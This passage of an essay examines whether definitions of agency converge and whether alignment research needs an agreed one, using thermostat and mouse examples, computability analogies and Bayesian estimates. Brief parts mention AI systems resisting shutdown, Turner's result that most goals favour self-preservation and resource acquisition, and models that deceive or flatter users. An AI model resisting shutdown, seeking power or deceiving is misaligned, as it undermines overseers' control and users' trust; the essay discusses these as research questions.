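1. An agent must be an individual, separate from its surroundings. The boundary could go around the thermostat alone or around the thermostat and its heater.
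2. It must be the source of its actions. In a causal model with only the temperature and the switch, the thermostat is what turns on the heating. In a model that includes the person who set the dial, the source may be that person.
3. It must have a goal. But even the broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° has one on some descriptions, and a utility function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour at all. Some further principle has to say which goals are meaningful.
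4. It must adapt its behaviour to the goal. If any change in output counts as adapting, the thermostat adapts whenever the room cools. If only a change in its rule counts, it never does.

A frame is a set of these four choices, and Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave an exact definition of frames and a proof to later work. Goals may be the hardest part to define exactly. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) proposes a model meant to meet similar conditions, but concedes that it is not yet fully clear how "meaningful" goals arise inside the system.

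Whether a system is an agent depends on the frame if the system meets all four conditions in at least one frame, because changing a single choice can then make one of them fail. If no frame satisfied all four together, the system would never be an agent, even if each condition depended on the frame separately. The thermostat is an agent if we draw the boundary around it, model only the temperature and the switch, accept the set temperature as its goal and count any change in output as adapting. It stops being one if we say that adapting requires a change in its rule.

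Even so, people can agree about something that is relative to a frame, as physicists do about kinetic energy. Suppose two 1 kg balls roll past a platform at 10 metres per second, one going east and the other west. Measured from the platform, each has 50 joules. Measured from a train going east at 10 metres per second, the first has 0 joules and the second has 200. The energy measured from the platform therefore doesn't determine the energy measured from the train, but the energy and momentum together do, by an exact formula.

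MEG has exact rules for some changes of frame. Doubling all the utilities, for example, leaves the score unchanged. It has no such rule for a change of goal. Suppose two mice can each leave a box by one of three exits. We score each mouse for two possible goals, each of which gives one exit utility 1 and the others 0.

| Mouse | Goes left | Goes to the middle | Goes right | MEG for left | MEG for right |
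|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 20% | 0% | 0.46 | 0.41 |
| Second | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.46 | 0.04 |

The mice have the same score for one goal but different scores for the other, so no formula can convert the first score into the second. The two balls with 50 joules each present the same problem, but knowing their momentum as well makes the conversion possible. Nobody has found a similarly small set of extra numbers for the mice. A mouse's full policy would be enough, but it is just a complete list of what the mouse does.

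Computability also depends on a choice of coding, as defenders of a single notion of agency can point out, but Stewart Shapiro's counting test removes the contrived codes, and all the remaining ones give the same computable functions. Nobody has a comparable test for frames, and ordinary frames give different answers about whether a thermostat is an agent. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose between frames but leave the question open. *looking for papers on general formalizations of agency*, a question posted online in May 2026, asks for a definition that could detect agents in an arbitrary physical system. It objects that many existing definitions quickly rely on terms like "goal", "belief" and "sensor", which an observer has to supply.

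Rajcic and Søgaard draw the stronger conclusion that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The second claim is right, but it doesn't make the score a matter of opinion, because anyone who calculates the first mouse's MEG for the left exit will get 0.46.

Differences in frame don't explain all the disagreement. Optimization power and MEG rank the random policy and the cautious policy in opposite orders even when both measures use the same goal, actions and default. The choice between ranking outcomes and assigning them utilities could be counted as part of the frame, but if a frame can include the measure itself, every disagreement becomes a difference in frame by definition, and citing frames no longer explains anything.

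### Agreement about degrees

A function is either computable or not, but agency seems to vary by degree. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) describes some accounts that place systems on a spectrum and others that rate them on several dimensions. Bent counts a system as an agent only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through multi-step plans, and keeps track of the state of its environment between interactions. Bent then grades agents on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, learning, autonomy, goals and coherence over time.

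Definitions that rank systems by degree of agency are harder to bring into agreement than definitions that only sort them into agents and non-agents. There are 1,024 ways to sort ten systems into those two groups, but 3,628,800 ways to rank them without ties. Agreement is harder still when definitions score systems on several dimensions. One system may be more autonomous and another better at learning, and then neither is more of an agent until somebody decides how much each dimension matters.

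Two scales can still agree closely enough to be useful, as the theory of Kolmogorov complexity shows. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. This depends on the programming language. But an interpreter, a program in language U that runs programs written in language V, lets us turn any V program into a U program by putting the interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, then for every string x

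K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

An interpreter in the other direction gives a similar limit with U and V swapped, so a string's two complexities never differ by more than a constant, however long the string is. Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each discovered this in the 1960s.

Suppose both interpreters are 10,000 bits long. A string with a complexity of 1,000,000 bits in one language has a complexity between 990,000 and 1,010,000 bits in the other, a difference of at most 1%. But if two short strings have complexities of 300 and 500 bits in one language, the other language may reverse their order. Agreement to within a constant is weaker than the agreement about computable functions, but it is enough for the definition of randomness by compression, which already allows for a constant.

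Existing measures of agency do not agree in this way, because they can disagree about large differences as well as small ones. Suppose the random policy and the cautious policy each make their choice 1,000 times, and we add up the scores. Relative to the random policy, the cautious policy has about −38 bits of optimization power and a MEG of about +11 bits. The gap between the two measures grows with every further choice, so no constant bounds it.

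The formula of Orseau and colleagues would not work if constants were ignored. If every program can count as a device, the agent description can be better than the device description by at most a fixed amount, so someone who disregards fixed amounts would have to conclude that nothing is much better described as an agent.

The idea that agency comes in degrees explains why the definitions agree about a rock on level ground and a mouse that adapts to everything, and why they have trouble with thermostats. It doesn't explain why a mouse that always avoids cheese gets the highest possible MEG and the lowest possible optimization power for the same goal, because that difference is too large for the mouse to be a borderline case.

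### No problem that needs a definition

Logicians of the 1920s had a strong reason to find out whether a general decision method existed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Heinrich Behmann, who worked with Hilbert, called such a method a "philosophers' stone" in a 1921 lecture and imagined leaving the proof of theorems to "mathematical laborers". G. H. Hardy told an audience in Cambridge in 1928 that he expected no such method to exist, and that this was fortunate, because otherwise "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". If Hardy was right, proving it would require an exact definition of a method.

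Agency has not had a problem like this. Foster worries about a program that monitors a cloud service and overspends before anyone notices, but engineers can write budget rules without deciding what an agent is. Bengio and colleagues could prove their theorem about harm without an exact definition of an agent. Many people do want a standard definition. Bent describes competing sets of benchmarks for agents, each based on its creators' assumptions. But a committee could meet that need by choosing a definition, as committees choose units of length, without proving anything.

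A proof that a certain kind of training can never produce an agent would have to cover every possible agent.

The history of computability supports this explanation only in part. Of the three original definitions, only Turing's came from work on the Entscheidungsproblem, so the problem can't explain why they agreed. It did give people a reason to compare the definitions and a use for the result. Definitions can also converge without such a problem, as those of weakly compact cardinals did. A pressing problem about agency would probably lead people to write better definitions, but if "agency" covers several concepts, they would only learn which one that problem requires.

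### What the lack of agreement is worth as evidence

Some invented numbers can show how far the lack of convergence should lower confidence in a single notion of agency. Suppose someone starts out giving 0.3 to the claim that such a notion exists. If it does, there is a 0.7 chance that definitions would not have converged on it by now. If it doesn't, they would certainly not have converged. By Bayes' rule, the new probability is

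(0.3 × 0.7) / (0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.21 / 0.91 ≈ 0.23

The drop from 0.3 to 0.23 is small because a lack of agreement is likely whether or not a single notion exists. The result depends on how quickly one assumes a single notion would have been found. The table uses a half-life of 117 years, the figure for famous conjectures, and one of 8 years, which treats the period from 1928 to 1936 as typical.

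| Half-life | Counting from | Chance of no convergence yet if a single notion exists | New probability of a single notion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 117 years | 2018 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 117 years | 2008 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 117 years | 1973 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| 8 years | 2018 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 8 years | 2008 | 0.21 | 0.08 |

So 0.7 is close to what we get if we treat agency as a famous conjecture that has been open since 1973. The starting probability matters at least as much. Someone who starts at 0.6 and multiplies the odds by 0.7 ends at 0.51.

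The calculation also assumes that definitions can't converge without a single notion to converge on. They could, for instance if everyone made the same mistake, but giving such convergence a 5% chance raises the answer only from 0.23 to 0.24. More importantly, the calculation counts only the absence of agreement and leaves out the cases in which two measures still conflicted after the goal and the default were fixed. Those cases are harder to reconcile with a single notion than a delay in reaching agreement is.

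If AI speeds up this kind of research as it has sped up mathematics, delay will become stronger evidence that there is no single notion of agency to find. Suppose that researchers now have an even chance of finding such a notion within two years if it exists. Another two years without convergence would then lower the probability that it exists from 0.23 to 0.13.

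## Whether alignment research needs one agreed definition

The lack of an agreed definition is a problem only if someone needs one. AI safety researchers have argued since 2018 about whether anyone does, mostly by asking whether an exact theory of rationality is possible and, if not, what a rough one would be good for.

### Momentum or fitness

According to the wiki page *Something like realism about rationality*, Ngo introduced the phrase "realism about rationality" in September 2018. He contrasted momentum, which obeys exact equations, with evolutionary fitness. Fitness is indispensable to biology, but nobody can write a simple equation for it in terms of an organism's traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body, genes and surroundings. A realist expects rationality to resemble momentum, while Ngo expected it to resemble fitness, partly because brains and neural networks are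 so messy.

Some of the mathematics of fitness is exact, though, such as the Price equation, which Filan mentioned. In its simplest form, the change in a population's average trait equals the covariance between the trait and the number of offspring, divided by the average number of offspring. Suppose half the plants in a field are 20 cm tall and leave one seedling each, and the other half are 30 cm tall and leave three. The seedlings grow as tall as their parents. The covariance is 5 and the average number of seedlings is 2, so the average height rises by 2.5 cm, from 25 to 27.5. The equation takes the numbers of seedlings as given, so somebody has to count them. Similarly, MEG's formula is exact, but an observer has to supply the goal.

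Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied that he also considered rationality closer to fitness, and that this hardly affected the case for studying it. He argued that biologists without a theory of evolution should want one, and that biologists have built further theories on fitness, such as the theory of why animals help their relatives.

Ngo then restated his objection. He accepted that one can know how something functions without knowing its nature, as physicists knew how voltage and current were related before they knew about electrons. But he was doubtful about the study of perfect rationality, because some concepts stop making sense at the extreme. For example, one mouse can be fitter than another, but "perfect fitness" means nothing. He now largely endorses the realism he criticised. In 2026 he wrote that the same principles of agency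 apply at every scale, and that alignment researchers can therefore learn from how economies, societies and governments work.

### How precise a theory has to be

Shah asked instead what people can build on a theory. A programmer who writes x + y in Python can ignore the circuits underneath, because addition practically never fails. This reliability lets engineers stack many layers, from logic gates up to search engines. A rougher theory can still support conclusions about what it directly describes. The theory of evolution, for example, explains why overusing antibiotics makes them less effective. But errors accumulate over longer chains of reasoning. If each step of an argument holds with probability 0.95 and nothing corrects the failures, the probability that ten steps all hold is about 0.6. Shah doubted that a theory of rationality would ever be precise enough for long chains, and he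 thought real AI systems were at least two layers above MIRI's theories.

Filan answered that people have built companies and constitutions on quite rough theories of management and liberty. Layers can also tolerate faults, as a computer does when a few transistors fail. Demski answered that in computer security, an argument needs only a few assumptions that are each very likely to be true, not an exact model of the attacker. Shah replied that the assumptions have to be true of the system people actually build, and that a rough theory gives little help in checking this.

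Shah's reply applies to the existing theorems about agency. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent maximises expected utility after every change to its environment, and nobody knows how to confirm this for a trained neural network.

The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy defended the search for an exact theory. She argued that planetary physics can explain which coastlines are possible, even though nobody expects a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. In her view, a human brain is as arbitrary an example of intelligence as Africa is of a continent, and a theory should describe the whole range. She compared such a theory to complexity theory, which shows what guarantees to expect even though it rarely provides the best algorithm for a problem. A critic objected that algorithms get messier as they get better. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices takes about n³ steps,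 a method that takes n^2.8 is more complicated, and one that takes n^2.4 is far more so. Kosoy replied that mathematicians can still work out how the number of steps depends on n.

The essay *Agent foundations* compares its author's work to Turing's, which did not depend on experiments. One commenter replied that computation may be the only concept that people could formalise so neatly. Definitions of related concepts support this view, since they agreed only partly or not at all. Another commenter pointed out that information theory and relativity also began with reasoning from first principles, so computation is at least not the only success of that approach.

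### Methods borrowed from computer science

Scientists test their ideas on the thing they study, and engineers try a solution and fix what breaks. Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argues that neither approach transfers easily to AI systems that don't exist yet and may be too dangerous to allow a second attempt. He recommends borrowing methods from theoretical computer science, whose researchers are good at learning from problems they cannot solve.

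Shimi's main example is the simplex algorithm, a standard way of finding the best plan under linear constraints, which is fast in practice but takes exponentially many steps on some inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this by showing that a little random noise in the input is enough to avoid the bad cases. Shimi sees the same pattern in the claim that most goals give an agent reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Alex Turner and colleagues proved a version of this claim for environments with certain symmetries, where most ways of shuffling a goal's rewards among the possible states favour such behaviour. Harmless goals exist, but they are rare, and a small change makes them harmful. The comparison also suggests how the argument could fail, since developers don't pick goals at random and might aim for the rare harmless ones.

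Shimi also borrows the idea of reduction. If an easy version of a problem is unsolvable, so is every harder version. Showing that a system cannot reliably learn a fixed goal would therefore also show that it cannot reliably learn changing goals, provided that changing goals are harder, which he admits is debatable.

Shimi's account of the word "tractable" is the most useful for defining agency. Complexity theorists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, even if that algorithm takes n^1,000 steps, which no computer could finish even for small inputs. They use this definition anyway because the class is easy to reason about (running one polynomial-time algorithm after another still takes polynomial time) and because exponents in practice are rarely above 3. A definition of agency could likewise be useful even if it misclassified some systems, such as certain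 thermostats.

### What different claims require

How much of a definition one needs depends on the claim:

| Claim | What the definition has to settle |
|---|---|
| Some agents resist being shut down | one clear example of an agent |
| No program can recognise every agent | what a program is, one clear agent and one clear non-agent |
| No agent of a certain kind can be safe, or all of them are | every agent of that kind |
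| This kind of training never produces an agent | every agent, though including some other systems does no harm |
| This model deceives users more than the last one did | what counts as deception in the tests |

Proving that no test can correctly sort all programs into agents and non-agents doesn't require an agreed definition of agency. Suppose everyone accepts that a program A is an agent and that a program that does nothing forever is not. For any Turing machine M, we can write a program that simulates M and, if M stops, runs A. This program behaves like A if M stops and otherwise does nothing, so a test that could always tell whether it was an agent would solve the halting problem. The argument is an instance of a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953. It works for any definition of agency that depends only on what a program eventually does and classifies the two clear cases as expected.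 Because the claim covers all possible tests, it does need a complete definition of computability. The theorem doesn't rule out a reliable test for one particular model.

Claims about all agents are more demanding. *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*, an online discussion, quotes a review that lists impossibility results among the aims of agent foundations. A proof that no agent can be safe under some condition fails if its definition of an agent excludes the exceptions. Researchers could avoid the disagreement by using a definition broad enough to cover all the others, since whatever holds for every system in a class also holds for any smaller class within it. But a very broad definition makes the theorem harder to prove and perhaps false. For example, if thermostats count as agents, training will produce agents all the time, and a theorem that it cannot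 produce them would be false.

Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 by researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus, wants more limited guarantees. These would show that a given training method makes the chance of unsafe behaviour tolerably low with enough training time and data. This requires exact definitions of the method and of unsafe behaviour, but not of an agent. Resolution plans to prove the guarantees under assumptions about training and then bring practice as close to those assumptions as it can, rather than prove them for neural networks as they are.

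Monitoring a particular model depends even less on an agreed definition. Researchers at Anthropic had AI agents devise training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery, that public benchmarks already measure. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. This work did not require a definition of agency, but a benchmark covers only the failures its designers thought of. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that somebody still has to judge how far good results on such benchmarks show that a model is safe.

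### When proofs become cheap

AI may soon make it easy to prove that two definitions are equivalent. *How AI is Changing the Nature of Mathematical Research* (Kearns and Roth, 2026) reports that AI tools can turn a high-level sketch into a rigorous proof. In agent foundations, AI has already helped connect two definitions.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two agents that make the same predictions can translate their concepts into each other's. Suppose someone rolls a loaded die 2,000 times. For anyone who knows the die's bias, the first 1,000 rolls give no further information about the second 1,000, and either half is enough to estimate the bias quite accurately. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with these properties a natural latent, and have defined it in two ways. The deterministic definition, made precise in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*,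 requires each half to fix the variable's value, so that the entropy remaining after seeing one half is close to zero. The stochastic definition allows the variable some randomness of its own, as long as someone who has seen one half learns nothing more about it from the other.

The deterministic definition is stricter, so the open question was whether a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. In August 2025, after four months of work, Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, but one step was invalid and they couldn't repair it. In March 2026 Lorell's collaborator still found language models "almost always useless" for anything novel in their work. That summer Lorell spent about a month getting newer models to write a proof in the proof assistant Lean, and succeeded. The proof showed that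 the best deterministic latent has at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Other people working with AI reduced this factor to 698, 517, 96 and finally less than 7, and a computer calculation showed that it must be more than 2.

This is agreement up to a constant factor between two versions of one idea, so it is little evidence about whether the idea is right. It also depends on how one compares the errors. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a copy of it that is wrong 10% of the time. A stochastic latent can reveal X on a random 1% of occasions and nothing otherwise. This makes X and Y slightly less dependent on each other but adds an error of 0.0047 bits. A deterministic latent cannot reveal X only 1% of the time, and the smallest error it can add while making X and Y at least as independent is 0.47 bits, a hundred times as much. The ratio grows without limit as the stochastic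 latent reveals X less often. The definitions therefore agree if one adds up all the errors, but not if the deterministic latent has to match the stochastic one on independence alone. Claude Opus 5 found this counterexample after one of the people working on the proof asked for the stronger result.

Hard open problems still cost more. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models a budget of $300 for each of 68 problems by Erdős that were open in August 2026. One model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 3%, or about two problems. But the equivalence proofs of the 1930s were fairly routine once the definitions existed. If proofs about agency are similar, researchers could check many definitions for equivalence. Twenty exact definitions make 190 pairs, and a counterexample showing that two definitions differ would be as informative as a proof that they are equivalent.

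The bottleneck would then be finding definitions worth comparing. Resolution says that "the hardest part of mathematics may be choosing good definitions". Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, where experts can verify success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may disagree. Proving a theorem is a crisp task, but choosing a definition looks fuzzy by their criterion. Even when given a theorem to prove, models have had help with ideas. The First Proof test took ten questions from mathematicians' current research. OpenAI initially claimed that one of its models had answered six correctly, but Anthropic (2026) notes that some of the prompts suggested what kind of argument to try.

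AI can help produce more definitions. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a project that Ngo mentored, defines new kinds of equilibrium for people in conflict with their future selves, using mathematics developed largely with AI. But someone who generates thousands of definitions may find some that agree by accident, or may adjust them until they agree. A thousand definitions make 499,500 pairs. If one unrelated pair in ten thousand happened to coincide, about 50 equivalence theorems would be due only to chance.

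### Definitions from similar models

Agreement between definitions is good evidence only if their authors would have made different mistakes, and AI models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more closely correlated errors, so improving accuracy alone may not solve the problem.

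Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 models judge the same claims, and found that up to 37% of what two models agreed on was false. If two judges accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂ and their errors have correlation ρ, they both accept a false claim with probability

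p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Two independent judges with error rates of 10% and 5% would both be wrong 0.5% of the time. In one set of tests, which read the verdicts from the models' internal activity, the error correlation ρ averaged 0.36 for models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. With the same error rates, two judges from the same family would then both be wrong 2.9% of the time, and two from different families 2.2%, still more than four times the rate for independent judges. In the tests themselves, mixing families lowered the rate of shared false acceptance only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the activity, mixing families raised it slightly.

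Some of the measured similarity may come from the test format. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that, apart from overall skill, the largest pattern 24 models shared across questions was a preference for certain answer letters. Ali also found that this pattern depended on one small model.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, so applying their results to definitions is an inference. In the earlier invented example of Kreisel's worry about systematic error, two wrong definitions coincided 10% of the time, so agreement made the odds ten to one that both were right. If wrong definitions coincided 87% of the time, the odds would be 1.15 to one. The true figure for definitions is probably lower than 87%, because a definition can be wrong in many more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question.

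Turing worked without knowing Church's definition, but current models were probably trained on most of the published definitions of agency. Their proposals may be closer to the later definitions of computability, written by people who already knew which functions to cover. A Lean proof that two such proposals are equivalent would not show whether both left out the same kind of agent. Finding that omission would take test cases that were not in the models' training data, or a direct analysis of agency like the one Turing gave for calculation.
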